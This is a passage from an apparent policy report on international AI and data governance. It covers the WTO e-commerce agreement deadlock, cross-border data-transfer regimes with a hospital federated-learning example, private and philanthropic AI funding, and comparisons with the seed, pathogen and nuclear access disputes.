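An agreement among only some WTO members is called a plurilateral. To become part of WTO law it has to go into Annex 4 of the organisation's founding treaty, and the treaty allows this "exclusively by consensus". Members can't fall back on a vote, so any of the 166 can block it.

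Seven members objected in February 2025: Bangladesh, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Türkiye. Brazil, Indonesia and Türkiye had taken part in the negotiations. Brazil thought the promises of help for developing countries were too weak. Indonesia and Türkiye opposed a permanent ban on customs duties, which would take away a possible source of revenue and a way to protect local digital industries. The parties could review the ban after five years, but could change it only if all of them agreed.

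Other objections had little to do with the agreement's text. India argued that adding the agreement to the WTO's rules would undermine the organization's own work programme on e-commerce, in which every member takes part. Bangladesh worried that partial agreements would draw attention away from subjects that matter more to poorer countries, such as farming. The agreement creates neither obligations nor rights for members that stay out, so they gain little by consenting to it and lose the chance to trade their consent for concessions elsewhere.

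Supporters reply that talks among all members have been stuck for years and that partial agreements keep the WTO relevant. Their request failed again in December 2025. India has also blocked a separate agreement on investment that 128 countries support, according to Financial Express' *E commerce moratorium to come up at WTO’s Geneva meeting*. India wants legal safeguards for all partial agreements before the WTO adds any of them.

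### Going ahead without consensus

On 28 March 2026, at the WTO ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, 66 members, including China, the EU, Japan and Britain, declared that they would adopt the Agreement on E-Commerce under interim arrangements without waiting any longer. DFAT's *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026), a joint statement by Australia, Japan and Singapore, says these members cover about 70% of world trade. The United States did not join. Kanth's *MC14* (2026), a report for the campaigning group Third World Network, lists the agreement's exceptions for security and personal data among the US reasons. Jose and Kaukab add that the United States wants a security exception that nobody can challenge at the WTO.

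The declaration is not yet law. The agreement enters into force 30 days after the 45th ratification, and the EU's ratification counts as 27, one for each member state, so the EU and 18 others would be enough. The other 39 participants couldn't reach 45 even if they all ratified. The group has therefore escaped India's veto but given the EU something close to a veto unless more countries join.

The participants also copied the WTO's dispute rules into an annex, with arbitrators to hear appeals. This could give them the working appeals system the WTO lacks. They still want to add the agreement to WTO law. If they do, the annex would mostly stop applying.

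A separate WTO ban on duties on electronic transmissions had covered all members since 1998 but lapsed after the same conference, according to Global Trade Review's *Breakaway group of WTO members adopts first global digital trade rules*. The United States had wanted to make the ban permanent, while Brazil and India sought a shorter extension.

Progress since then has been slow. In June the coordinators called mid-2027 an "ambitious but feasible" target for the 45 ratifications, according to the WTO's *Members discuss preparations to bring E-Commerce Agreement into force by mid-2027*. It counted 67 participants, probably because it included the EU as well as its 27 member states. Chile said it would soon join. Switzerland opened a public consultation on the agreement in October, which runs until 28 January 2027 (Ziegler, 2026, in *WTO*).

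The main dispute is now over whether the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, may receive and record the participants' ratifications, as they asked her to do and she agreed. In July, Pakistan said it had no problem with the agreement's substance but objected to the use of WTO staff and institutions without members' consent, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). India, Brazil and the United States also questioned the arrangement. Okonjo-Iweala replied that international law allowed it and WTO rules didn't prevent it. The United States criticised her again in October and the EU defended her, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026).

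Jane Kelsey, a law professor in New Zealand whom Kanth quotes, thinks the group is passing off an outside treaty as a WTO instrument and setting a dangerous precedent. An openly separate treaty would be less controversial, but the participants would then have to pay for their own secretariat and dispute system. They could replace the director-general's role quite cheaply, so this dispute alone is unlikely to stop the agreement.

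India proposed safeguards for plurilateral agreements in September. Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026) predicts that it will be a long time before anyone knows whether India's resistance is softening. In October, Trade β Blog's *Subscriber note. Taking stock* (2026) found no real progress on any of the main subjects before the WTO.

### What other bodies offer

Several other bodies deal with the question that the WTO negotiators dropped. They promote different rules, and only some of those rules can make a data transfer legal.

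| Venue | Who takes part | What it promotes | Effect on a transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 and OECD | Mostly rich democracies | "Data free flow with trust" | None directly |
| Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules Forum | A small group of economies, including the US and Japan | Privacy certificates for companies | Helps where national law accepts the certificate |
| EU adequacy decisions | The European Commission, after assessing a country | Protection essentially equivalent to the EU's | Allows transfers without a special contract |
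| UN working group on data governance | Governments, companies, researchers and civil society | Common principles and shared benefits | Recommendations only |
| World Data Organization | Mostly companies | Research, training and certification | None unless governments accept its certificates |

In 2019 Japan proposed "data free flow with trust", the idea that governments should let data move if they trust each other to protect it. The OECD now hosts technical work on it. In 2022 the OECD's members and the EU agreed on principles for when police and intelligence agencies may demand personal data from companies. The principles addressed one of the main reasons for distrust, but they didn't oblige any country to accept transfers.

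The Privacy Rules Forum grew out of a scheme in APEC, a group of Pacific economies that includes China and Russia. The United States, Japan and five others founded the separate forum in 2022 so they could admit members from outside the region without APEC's consensus. An approved private body checks and certifies a company's privacy practices. The company still has to obey national law, and the EU doesn't treat the certificate as a substitute for its own safeguards.

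An adequacy decision has the strongest legal effect, but the EU makes it alone and can withdraw it. The EU's highest court struck down two arrangements for data transfers to the United States, in 2015 and 2020, and a third has been in place since 2023. Japan and the EU did coordinate in the strict sense when they recognised each other's systems in 2019 after joint talks.

The Commission on Science and Technology for Development set up the UN group, as requested in the Global Digital Compact of 2024. Its topics include options for safe data flows and ways to share the benefits of data. The group is due to report to the General Assembly no later than the session that began in September 2026.

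China has also backed a new body, the World Data Organization, which held its first general meeting in Beijing on 30 March 2026, two days after the Yaoundé declaration, according to Xinhua's *World Data Organization established in Beijing* (2026). SESEC's *World Data Organization Launches in Beijing as “WTO for Data”* reports more than 200 members, nearly 70% of them companies, from over 40 countries. The comparison with the WTO is misleading because the organization can't bind states, and CADE's *China launches World Data Organization to address global data governance* describes it as a non-governmental platform. Its planned certificates could still become useful if Chinese regulators accepted them for data exports.

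These bodies don't all compete. Muhammadou Kah, vice chair of the UN working group, was a featured guest at the Beijing meeting, according to Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Ambassador Kah Featured at the World Data Organization*. But a company that satisfies one set of rules may have to start again to satisfy the next.

### X-rays from three countries

Suppose a public hospital in Munich, a private one in Osaka and a public one in Shanghai want to train a model that spots early lung disease. Munich has chest X-rays from 20,000 patients, and the other two have 15,000 each. The EU, Japan and China all support the WTO agreement, so this should be a favourable case for sharing data.

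The agreement would hardly help. It would keep the images free of customs duties, but no hospital planned to pay any. It also excludes most measures on government-held information, which probably includes the images in the two public hospitals.

The hospitals first need a legal basis to use the images for research. X-rays linked to patients are sensitive personal data in all three places, and a patient scanned in 2019 is unlikely to have agreed to AI training abroad. Each country allows some research without new consent, but the conditions differ. The radiologists' reports, which are used to label the images for training, may also be under copyright.

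The hospitals then have to choose where to put the pool.

| Location of the pool | Munich's images | Osaka's images | Shanghai's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich | Stay in place | Can go, because Japan recognises the EU | Need a Chinese security assessment |
| Osaka | Can go, because the EU recognises Japan | Stay in place | Need a Chinese security assessment |
| Shanghai | Need a special contract and evidence of equivalent protection | Need consent or equivalent safeguards | Stay in place |

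Shanghai's images need the assessment because rules from 2024 require one for sensitive data on more than 10,000 people in a year. With images from 9,000 patients, the hospital could normally file a standard contract with the regulator instead. Moving the German images to China is harder. In 2025 Ireland's privacy regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mainly because staff in China could open European users' data and the company hadn't shown that the data had equivalent protection there. TikTok appealed.

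Osaka looks like the best place for the pool, but images held there would still be subject to different rules depending on where they came from. Japanese law lets a hospital send its own patients' data to a foreign company that has a certificate from the privacy scheme. Under the EU's decision on Japan, that certificate isn't enough for data that came from Europe. If the hospitals hired a certified company in Singapore to train the model, they could send it the Japanese images because of its certificate, but they would need another basis for sending the German ones. They would have to separate the images by origin or apply the strictest rule to all of them.

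A pool in Munich would have another problem if an American cloud company stored it. A US warrant could require the company to hand over images, but complying could break EU law, which restricts transfers in response to foreign court orders that don't rest on an international agreement.

Truly anonymous data falls outside EU privacy law, but removing names doesn't reliably make data anonymous. In 2022, researchers in Germany trained a network that could tell with about 95% accuracy whether two chest X-rays came from the same person. Someone with a named X-ray of a patient might therefore be able to find that patient's other X-rays in a shared dataset. In 2025, the EU's highest court held that data with names replaced by codes might not count as personal for a recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone, which makes sharing such data easier in some cases.

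### Training without moving the data

The hospitals could leave the images where they are and move the model instead, a method called federated learning. A coordinator sends all three hospitals the same starting model. Each trains it on its own images and sends back the changed weights. The coordinator averages them, giving more influence to hospitals with more images, and sends out the result for another round:

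new weight = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

Here n is the number of images at a hospital and w is the value it sends back. If Munich sends back 0.20 for one weight, Osaka 0.30 and Shanghai 0.50, the new value is (4,000 + 4,500 + 7,500) / 50,000, or 0.32. The hospitals repeat this for every weight over many rounds.

The method has worked across borders. In the EXAM project, which published its results in 2021, twenty institutions in several countries trained a model to predict from chest X-rays and other records how much oxygen Covid patients would need. The shared model performed 16% better on average than models trained on a single institution's data.

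Federated learning avoids sending the images abroad but doesn't remove every legal question. The model's weights can reveal information about the training data, sometimes enough for an attacker to reconstruct images. The hospitals can reduce this risk by adding random noise, which can make the model less accurate, or by using encryption that shows the coordinator only the combined result. EU privacy regulators said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, so lawyers may have to check the weights before the weights leave Munich. Each hospital also needs its own chips, so the method suits poorer hospitals least.

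Another option is a secure research room, where outside researchers run their analysis on the hospital's computers and take away only approved results. They may have to travel there, because logging in from abroad can count as a transfer, as it did in the TikTok case.

Keeping files within a country also doesn't stop others from working out some of the information in them. Zable and Verhulst describe a navigation app in Taiwan that displayed accurate countdowns for red lights. The official timings were on a protected government network, but the company worked them out from how vehicles stopped and started. Governments that notice this may also want to control what others learn from data, which would be even harder to write into a treaty than control over the data itself.

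Lancieri and colleagues expect fragmentation with occasional bursts of cooperation. They think some countries may accept having worse AI models if this keeps them ahead of others. Hospitals have less reason to think this way, and a contract between three of them doesn't need approval from 166 governments. But the contract has to specify who owns the finished model and what each hospital pays to use it. Otherwise a hospital could supply thousands of images and then have to buy the model at full price. Countries that supply genetic sequence data have made a similar complaint.

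## Do companies, foundations and researchers ease deadlock or deepen it?

Like the three hospitals, a company that lends computing time or a foundation that pays for a dataset doesn't have to wait for governments to agree. Such help isn't coordination in the strict sense, but it can change who gets AI resources while governments are still talking. It can also change how much governments want a deal. Companies, foundations and researchers affect the outcome in five main ways:

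- They own the resource. Anthropic, for example, chose which organisations could test Mythos Preview in April 2026.
- They can work with one government at a time. Current AI, the non-profit partnership that France and others launched at the Paris summit, worked with the Indian government's language unit on a pocket-sized device that runs AI offline in 22 Indian languages, according to The Next Web's *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (2026).
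- They sit in the forums and help to pay for them. Amazon Web Services and Microsoft were founding contributors to a coalition for AI training that ITU (2025) announced.
- They supply evidence. In November 2026 researchers estimated that 403 large American data centres had used about 82 terawatt-hours of electricity in a year, or 1.8% of US consumption, as Valori's *Presenti ai tavoli, assenti alle firme* reports.
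- They can publish models and data without waiting for states. In April 2026 GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, and the AI company Pleias released an open-source model that identifies 61 African languages, according to *LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects Covering 50+ African Languages*.

### Who sits on the AI for Good Global Commission

The ITU launched this commission on 2 July 2026. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, are its co-chairs. The 44 founding members named in Salesforce's *Global leaders launch AI for Good Global Commission* (2026) fall into four groups:

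| Group | Members | Who they include |
|---|---|---|
| Company executives and investors | 27 | Heads of Nvidia, Amazon and ZTE, and a co-founder of Anthropic |
| National leaders and ministers | 8 | Rwanda, Estonia, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Namibia, Nigeria, Singapore, Togo |
| Officials of international bodies | 6 | ITU, UNESCO, WTO, African Union and two UN agencies |
| Foundations and trade bodies | 3 | Human Technology Foundation, The B Team, GSMA |

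The Commission has more direct ties to AI suppliers than the UN's other bodies do. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, three of the five companies that own most of the world's AI chips, all have seats. Their executives could agree to set aside computing time for poorer countries, but they couldn't promise to deliver chips everywhere because the US government is not a member. Singapore's digital minister and Nvidia's Jensen Huang both sit on the Commission, but neither can issue the American licence that Singaporean-owned companies now need for Nvidia's advanced chips.

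In *Africa Takes Eight Seats on New AI for Good Global Commission*, Whitehead (2026) counts eight African seats. National leaders or ministers hold four, and an African Union commissioner holds one. The other three seem to belong to the heads of the phone company MTN, UNESCO and the WTO. The UNESCO and WTO heads come from Egypt and Nigeria respectively, but answer to all of their organisations' members.

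The AI for Good Global Commission says it convenes leaders, examines how AI develops and advocates shared priorities. One of its three focus areas is closing gaps in infrastructure and skills, especially in developing countries. Commissioners meet once a year at an ITU summit and can seek public-private commitments, but they cannot make rules or compel anyone to contribute. They reviewed progress and discussed next steps at an online meeting this autumn. KT Press' *Kagame Co-Chairs Global Commission Pushing for AI Benefits to Reach Everyone* (2026) mentions no offer of chips or money.

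The ITU modelled the Commission on a broadband commission it set up with UNESCO in 2010. In *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) treats the older body as a warning because a quarter of the world's people are still offline after 15 years of advocacy. That is a harsh test, since the share of people online has more than doubled in that time. But phone companies and governments paid for most of the networks, so it is hard to know how much the advocacy contributed to that growth.

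No campaign group or university has a seat on the Commission. In an open letter published with ECNL's *Calling for meaningful civil society participation* (2026), more than 45 organisations and experts asked the ITU to change this. The Commission says more members will join. The UN Security Council's September meeting on AI also had little outside representation. Yoshua Bengio, of the UN's scientific panel, was the only invited speaker from outside the industry, according to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*.

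Campaign groups have no chips to share, so giving them seats wouldn't increase the supply. But they can raise problems that buyers and sellers have little reason to mention. Current AI's chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, says developers have used missionaries' Bible translations to train models in some Indigenous languages before the communities agreed to anything. A government and a company could agree on the price of such a model without discussing whether the communities had consented.

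Companies may have more influence in the ITU's technical work, where they can directly help draft standards. Stokel-Walker reports that Huawei, China Mobile, the French firm Thales and the French and Korean governments back a new group on verifying the identity of AI agents. A state-backed Chinese institute leads related work on testing models. If suppliers or regulators made these voluntary standards a condition of sale, companies that helped write a test would have an advantage over a ministry that saw it only after publication.

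### A pledge without the largest suppliers

Turkey and the ITU launched the *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* on 16 November 2026 at COP31, the annual UN climate conference. The voluntary pledge aims to reduce AI's environmental costs and help countries use AI against climate change. Signatories also support "enhanced and equitable access to computing capacity, data, training and concessional support" for climate projects, particularly in developing countries. The text contains no quantities and creates no new obligations.

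| When | Endorsements | Governments | Who gave the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November | 80, with 271 specific commitments | No separate figure | Turkey's industry minister |
| At launch, in a report of 18 November | 90 | 9 | Reuters |
| After the conference closed | Dozens of organisations | 11 | Discover Magazine |

The minister's figures come from Anadolu Agency's *Antalya Yapay Zeka Taahhüdü'ne 80 destek beyanı, 271 somut taahhüt* (2026). The counts of 80 and 90 may differ only because they were made at different times. The Korea Times' *COP31 AI pledge fails to lure US Big Tech* (2026), which carries the Reuters story, says that every government except South Korea's represented a small country. The later list in Discover Magazine (2026) doesn't fit that description well, because it includes Brazil, Germany, Turkey, Colombia and Algeria, and only two governments appear to have joined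 after the launch.

A voluntary scheme has an advantage at a climate conference because it doesn't need the consensus among nearly 200 countries that formal texts require. Turkey and the ITU could launch the pledge without anyone's consent, and companies could join directly. The Rio Times' *Antalya Climate Summit Launches AI Pledge* (2026) reports that endorsers other than governments must choose at least one specific commitment. The ITU publishes the list of endorsers and will accept new ones until the next conference, at the end of 2027. Endorsers are to review progress at each conference until 2030.

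Alibaba is the only large technology company to have signed. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia did not sign, and neither did the American and Chinese governments. Yet at least 495 delegates at the conference had links to the AI supply chain, about twice as many as a year earlier, according to a count by the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports that Valori cites. The count includes data centre builders, makers of electrical parts and energy companies.

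The missing signatures matter more for access than for the environmental promises. A company can use cleaner power without signing anything, and Amazon has its own target of cutting the carbon intensity of its electricity by 65% between 2019 and 2030. But endorsers can share only the computing capacity they have, and few of them apart from Alibaba are likely to have much.

Earlier schemes attracted more supporters. At the 2024 climate conference, over 1,000 governments, companies and other groups endorsed a declaration on digital technology, according to IT-Online's *COP29* (2024). A coalition for sustainable AI launched in Paris in February 2025 with 11 countries and 37 technology companies among its members. EIN Presswire's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) lists the partners by type. The Antalya organisers had less time to collect names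 and asked for specific commitments, so a smaller number isn't necessarily a worse result.

Even a pledge with many large signatories can lose them quickly. Valori cites the example of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which 43 banks founded in 2021 to align their lending with climate goals. It grew to more than 140 members, but the six largest American banks left within about two months after Donald Trump's re-election. Like the alliance, the Antalya pledge has no penalty for leaving, and it has none for staying and doing nothing. Evan Tachovsky of the World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, thinks the pledge points in the right direction but lacks the accountability to change what countries and companies do.

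### Deals with one government at a time

Companies have more to offer a government when they can set the terms themselves. In May 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme to help governments build data centres in their own countries and offer citizens locally adapted versions of ChatGPT. In return, partner countries were to invest in OpenAI's wider data centre programme. OpenAI said it would coordinate the projects with the US government. The first partner was the United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI is to use part of a planned data centre campus in Abu Dhabi.

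European companies are making similar arrangements within Europe. On 3 December 2026 the French president and the Dutch prime minister announced that eight large companies would work together on AI projects. In one, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral plan to build computing capacity in Europe, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). The announcement did not include the number of chips.

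The location of the machines only partly determines who can cut off a user:

| Offer | Where the model runs | Who could end access |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's partnership data centres | Partner country | OpenAI, the operator, the host state or the US government |
| Mistral and ASML's planned capacity | Europe | The operators, or European governments through their laws |
| Free credits for Microsoft's or Google's cloud | The companies' data centres | The companies, or the US government through its export rules |
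| Current AI's offline device | In the user's hand | Nobody, once the user has it |

A state that hosts a data centre gains some bargaining power because it controls the land and the electricity, but it doesn't get the weights of OpenAI's models. The American order on Fable in June also showed that Washington can interrupt a service even when the developer wants to continue it.

These deals could make a collective agreement harder to reach. Suppose ten governments want to train a shared language model that costs 60 and is worth 10 to each of them. If all ten split the cost, each pays 6 and gains 4. A company then offers some of them a private deal worth 5. If three accept, the other seven each pay about 8.6 and gain about 1.4. If a fourth accepts, the remaining six each pay 10 and gain nothing, so the project collapses. The four governments with private deals each gain 5 instead of 4, but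 the total gain falls from 40 to 20.

The example depends on a cost that stays the same however many governments take part, which is mostly true of training a model. A shared computing centre would suffer less from losing members, because a smaller group could buy fewer chips. A government can also use a private offer to get better terms elsewhere, as it might use a Chinese offer through WAICO.

There is little evidence so far that such deals have led governments to leave joint schemes. France, for example, backs the Mistral project but also belongs to EuroHPC and helps fund Current AI. The United Arab Emirates has less need of a UN arrangement because of its separate deals, but it is an unusual case.

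### What the foundations have paid for

Current AI started with $400 million, including €100 million from the French government, and has raised little more since. It aims for $2.5 billion over five years, according to MacArthur Foundation's *New partnership to promote public interest AI*. Its first grants, made in June 2026, totalled $3.2 million, less than 1% of the money committed to it. They went to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon for work such as datasets in more than 50 African languages. Current AI has also spent money on its own projects, including the Indian device and Alpha Chat, an open-source chatbot that ten organisations built in seven weeks.

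Bdeir rejects the idea that scale is always the right measure. She has a point about language data. The African Next Voices project, with Gates Foundation support, recorded 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages on a $2.2 million grant, or about $244 an hour. Her argument is weaker for chips, because $3.2 million would buy only about 100 H200s at early 2025 prices, not counting servers or electricity.

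The most useful of these schemes for the Ethiopian health ministry is LINGUA Africa, run by Microsoft, the Gates Foundation, Google's charitable arm and an African research group. One of its 26 projects, led by the World Health Organization, will build language resources for healthcare in Amharic and nine other languages. Funded projects must contribute openly licensed resources, according to ICTworks' *$250,000 for African Language AI Projects* (2026). The ministry should therefore be able to use some of the results without joining anything.

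The largest awards are $250,000 in cash and $400,000 in computing credits, which recipients spend on Microsoft's Azure or Google Cloud. If renting a chip costs $5 an hour, $400,000 pays for eight chips running non-stop for about 14 months. The project then needs other funding, and because moving to a different cloud takes work, the donors may gain a paying customer. However, the open licence lets others run the results elsewhere.

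| Programme | Money promised or sought | Grants awarded | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current AI | Over $400 million raised, $2.5 billion sought | $3.2 million in the first round | Language data and open tools |
| LINGUA Africa | Set by the awards | At most $6.5 million in cash and $10.4 million in credits | African language data and applications |
| Gates Foundation | $1 billion | No total for this commitment | AI for health, education and farming |
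| OpenAI Foundation's community fund, 2026 | $50 million | $50 million | Non-profits in the United States |
| Proposed UN fund | $1 billion to $3 billion sought | None | Compute, data and skills in poorer countries |

Much charitable money for AI stays in rich countries. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 recipients, all in the United States, that share $50 million, more than 15 times Current AI's first round of grants. Humanity AI, a joint fund of several American foundations, also limited its $10 million call for proposals to American non-profits (Humanity AI, 2026).

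The Gates Foundation's $1 billion is also aimed at poorer countries. In September 2026 the foundation brought together 60 partners, including Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation, in a coalition to improve AI in neglected languages. Boston 25 News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* reports that the partners were still working out how to govern it. A secretariat will track what each partner promised, which is more follow-up than the AI summits provide.

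### Has private help taken the pressure off governments?

Private donors have filled part of the gap in language data and skills. They have done much less about compute, where they mostly offer temporary credits, and none of these programmes gives a poorer country a lasting right to chips or closed models.

Private money is unlikely to have caused the original deadlock over the UN fund. Governments avoided committing to the fund in September 2024, before Current AI existed and two years before the Gates Foundation announced its $1 billion. Recipients haven't lost interest in the fund, as their requests in Geneva and New York in 2026 showed.

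The larger risk is that private programmes compete with the UN fund for donors. Guterres expected philanthropies to provide much of the fund's money, but a foundation that runs its own programme can choose the countries and projects itself, while one that pays into the fund has to share those choices. Governments that don't want to contribute can also point to the private programmes as evidence that help is already coming. If large donors put part of their money into the fund once it opens, their own programmes will look more like a start on the problem than a substitute for a public agreement.

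## Is fragmentation the cause of deadlock, or is it rivalry between states?

Private programmes can start without a public agreement, but governments have still failed to reach one. One explanation is fragmentation, with so many bodies dealing with AI that no state has to settle in any of them. The other is rivalry between states, which see AI as a source of power and don't want to help competitors get it. Earlier disputes over seeds, viruses and nuclear technology don't fit either explanation well. Governments have been stuck over viruses while negotiating in a single body, and Cold War rivals used several bodies to agree on terms for sharing nuclear technology.

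### What each explanation predicts

Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, distinguish two kinds of cooperation problem. First-order problems are geopolitical. No world government can enforce an agreement, so each state has to judge whether the others will keep their word. Second-order problems come from international institutions, which have more members than they used to, adapt slowly, face more complex issues and have overlapping mandates. Roberts and colleagues think AI governance faces both, and that dysfunctional institutions make rivalry between states harder to manage.

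Fragmentation is only one of these second-order problems. An organisation with no competitors can still be slow, short of money or blocked by a rule that requires consensus.

If fragmentation is the main cause of deadlock, states should reach a deal sooner when one body handles the dispute than when several do, because neither side can hold out for a more favorable forum the way suppliers and recipients did in the earlier bargaining example. If rivalry is the main cause, talks should stall even in a single body, especially over chips, data or models with military value, and allies should agree more easily than rivals.

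A small model shows why rivalry would have this effect. Two states can make a deal worth 100, of which one gets a and the other gets 100 − a. Each state also counts every unit the other gains as a loss of k to itself, so the first state's payoff is:

payoff = a − k × (100 − a)

Without a deal, both states get 0, so the first state accepts only if a is at least 100k / (1 + k). The second state needs the same minimum.

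| Rivalry (k) | Smallest share each state accepts | Shares for the first state that both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Anything from 0 to 100 |
| 0.5 | 33.3 | 33.3 to 66.7 |
| 0.8 | 44.4 | 44.4 to 55.6 |
| 1 | 50 | Only 50 |
| 1.2 | 54.5 | None |

The formula doesn't include the number of forums, so merging forums wouldn't widen the range. But as long as k is below 1, rivals can still make a deal that benefits both about equally. The narrow agreement on AI incidents that the United States and China reached in September 2026 may be an example.

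States can also disagree about the price of something without being rivals. A hospital and a drug company may fail to agree on what a medicine should cost, even though neither wants to weaken the other. A stalled negotiation in a single body is therefore evidence against fragmentation as the cause, but it doesn't show that rivalry was.

Chatham House argues that competition between the United States and China has brought talks on global AI governance to a standstill, but it also points to weak institutions and to companies with far more money and expertise than their regulators. Comparing disputes where these factors occurred in different combinations can help show how much each one matters.

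### Three earlier disputes over access

| | Seeds and genetic sequence data | Pandemic pathogens | Nuclear technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main bodies | Plant Treaty and biodiversity convention | World Health Organization (WHO) | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Non-Proliferation Treaty, Nuclear Suppliers Group |
| Main parties | Countries with seed and biotech companies, countries that provide plants | Countries that make vaccines, countries that want guaranteed supplies | Countries that sell nuclear technology, countries that want it |
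| Decision rule | Consensus | Consensus in practice | Consensus among suppliers, then national licences |
| Bargain | Samples in return for a share of the benefits | Samples and data in return for vaccines and medicines | Technology in return for inspections and a promise not to build weapons |
| State of the deal in late 2026 | Reforms postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Unfinished, with a target of May 2027 | In operation, with some serious breaches |

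### Seeds: wide access, little money

The conflict over plant genetic resources led to the Plant Treaty, which governments adopted in 2001 at the FAO, the UN's food agency. The treaty had 152 parties at the end of 2024, according to the FAO. Members put samples of certain crops into a shared system, and breeders can take them under a standard contract. A company that sells a variety bred from these samples must pay into a common fund if it doesn't let others use the variety for further breeding; otherwise payment is voluntary.

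Access has worked fairly well, but payment has not. The online system for these contracts had 28,661 users by August 2025, about three times as many as in 2022, according to the FAO. But users had supplied only 2.2% of the fund's income up to May 2025, while voluntary contributions from governments made up 90%, according to another FAO document.

Governments have spent twelve years trying to fix the Multilateral System of the International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture (ITPGRFA). The talks failed again in Lima in November 2025, after 14 meetings of the working group, according to IISD's *No consensus on measures to enhance ITPGRFA's Multilateral System*. Developed countries wanted the system to cover all plant genetic resources for food and farming, and developing countries wanted mandatory payments in return. These would include payments for using digital sequence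 data (computer records of an organism's genetic code), because a breeder who has the sequence may not need the seed.

The two sides were close on the form of payment. The European Commission's *Annex to the Council Decision* (2025) supported subscriptions that would give the fund a predictable income, provided users found them acceptable. But the Lima draft would have settled the system's structure at once and left the payment rates until 2027. Down To Earth's *The Lima standoff and the rise of "biodiversity cartels"*, an opinion piece, explains that developing countries saw this as a trap, because they would have given up their main bargaining chip before knowing the rates. On the last day the Swiss chair proposed a compromise. Countries from Latin America, Africa, the Near East and Asia rejected it, according to *Seed Treaty* (Ramakrishnan and Fernandez Pradel, 2025), a report for the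 campaigning group Third World Network. Amendments need consensus, so the whole package moved to the 2027 meeting.

Sequence data also comes under the UN biodiversity convention, which has its own scheme, the Cali Fund, that companies using such data can pay into voluntarily. At the convention's conference in Yerevan in October 2026, governments confirmed a recommended rate of 1% of profit or 0.1% of turnover but left other rules unfinished until 2028, according to Miljö & Utveckling's Swedish report *Cop17*. The fund aims to raise at least $1 billion a year, which at the 0.1% rate would require companies with a combined turnover of $1 trillion to contribute. When the conference closed, pledges totalled only $10,000, according to a WWF statement in Common Dreams' *Global Summit Ends Without Securing Finance Commitments Needed to Protect Biodiversity*.

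The overlap probably makes agreement harder, because a company that faces a mandatory payment under one treaty can point to the voluntary scheme under the other. Yet the accounts of Lima describe a quarrel about who pays and when, with little argument about which treaty should decide. Governments have also failed to raise the money within the biodiversity convention, so handing the subject to one of the two bodies might just move the quarrel there.

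### Pathogens: one body and still no deal

Vaccine makers need samples or genetic sequences of a new virus. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many poorer countries shared samples or sequences quickly and then waited a long time for vaccines. WHO members adopted a Pandemic Agreement by consensus in May 2025, but left the terms for sharing pathogens and the resulting benefits to an annex due within a year (Mondaq, *The Pathogen Access And Benefit Sharing (PABS) Impasse*).

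The agreement can't open for ratification until the annex is ready. This delays a commitment under which manufacturers would donate at least 10% of their vaccines, tests and treatments in a pandemic and reserve a further 10% for the WHO at cost. Cullinan (2026), in *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'*, describes the two camps. African countries and an alliance called the Group for Equity want each manufacturer to sign a binding contract with the WHO before receiving the data. They submitted draft contracts in December 2025 with the support of more than 80 countries. The EU prefers open databases and several routes to access, and its chief negotiator calls the contracts a "transactional approach".

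Hindustan Times' *WHO's pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing* lists Norway, Switzerland, Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea on the EU's side. Nearly every regional group that spoke at the opening of the September 2026 round asked for standard contracts, according to *Developing Countries Unite Over Need for Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026). *WHO* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that the round ended without consensus, although delegates told Third World Network that positions had moved closer. After another round in November, members were aiming to finish by May 2027, a year late, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

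The habit of deciding by consensus doesn't fully explain the delay either. The WHO's constitution lets its Assembly adopt an agreement by a two-thirds vote, and developing countries have enough votes to do so. But a country that lost the vote could refuse to ratify the agreement, and its manufacturers would then have no obligations under it.

This case counts against the idea that a single body would end a deadlock. It also offers little support for rivalry in the strict sense, because the two sides mostly disagree about what each owes the other. The EU opposes the contracts, but not because it fears that Guyana or Nepal will become a threat, and the United States, which has left the WHO, isn't blocking the talks from inside.

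The WHO has also solved a smaller version of this problem. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus because it feared it wouldn't be able to afford vaccines that foreign companies made from them. In 2011 WHO members agreed on a framework for pandemic flu. Manufacturers that use the WHO's flu laboratories now pay a combined $28 million a year, and many have signed contracts promising the organisation part of their output in a pandemic. The same body has so far failed to agree on binding contracts for other pathogens, so the number of forums can't explain the difference.

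### Nuclear technology: rivals and several bodies

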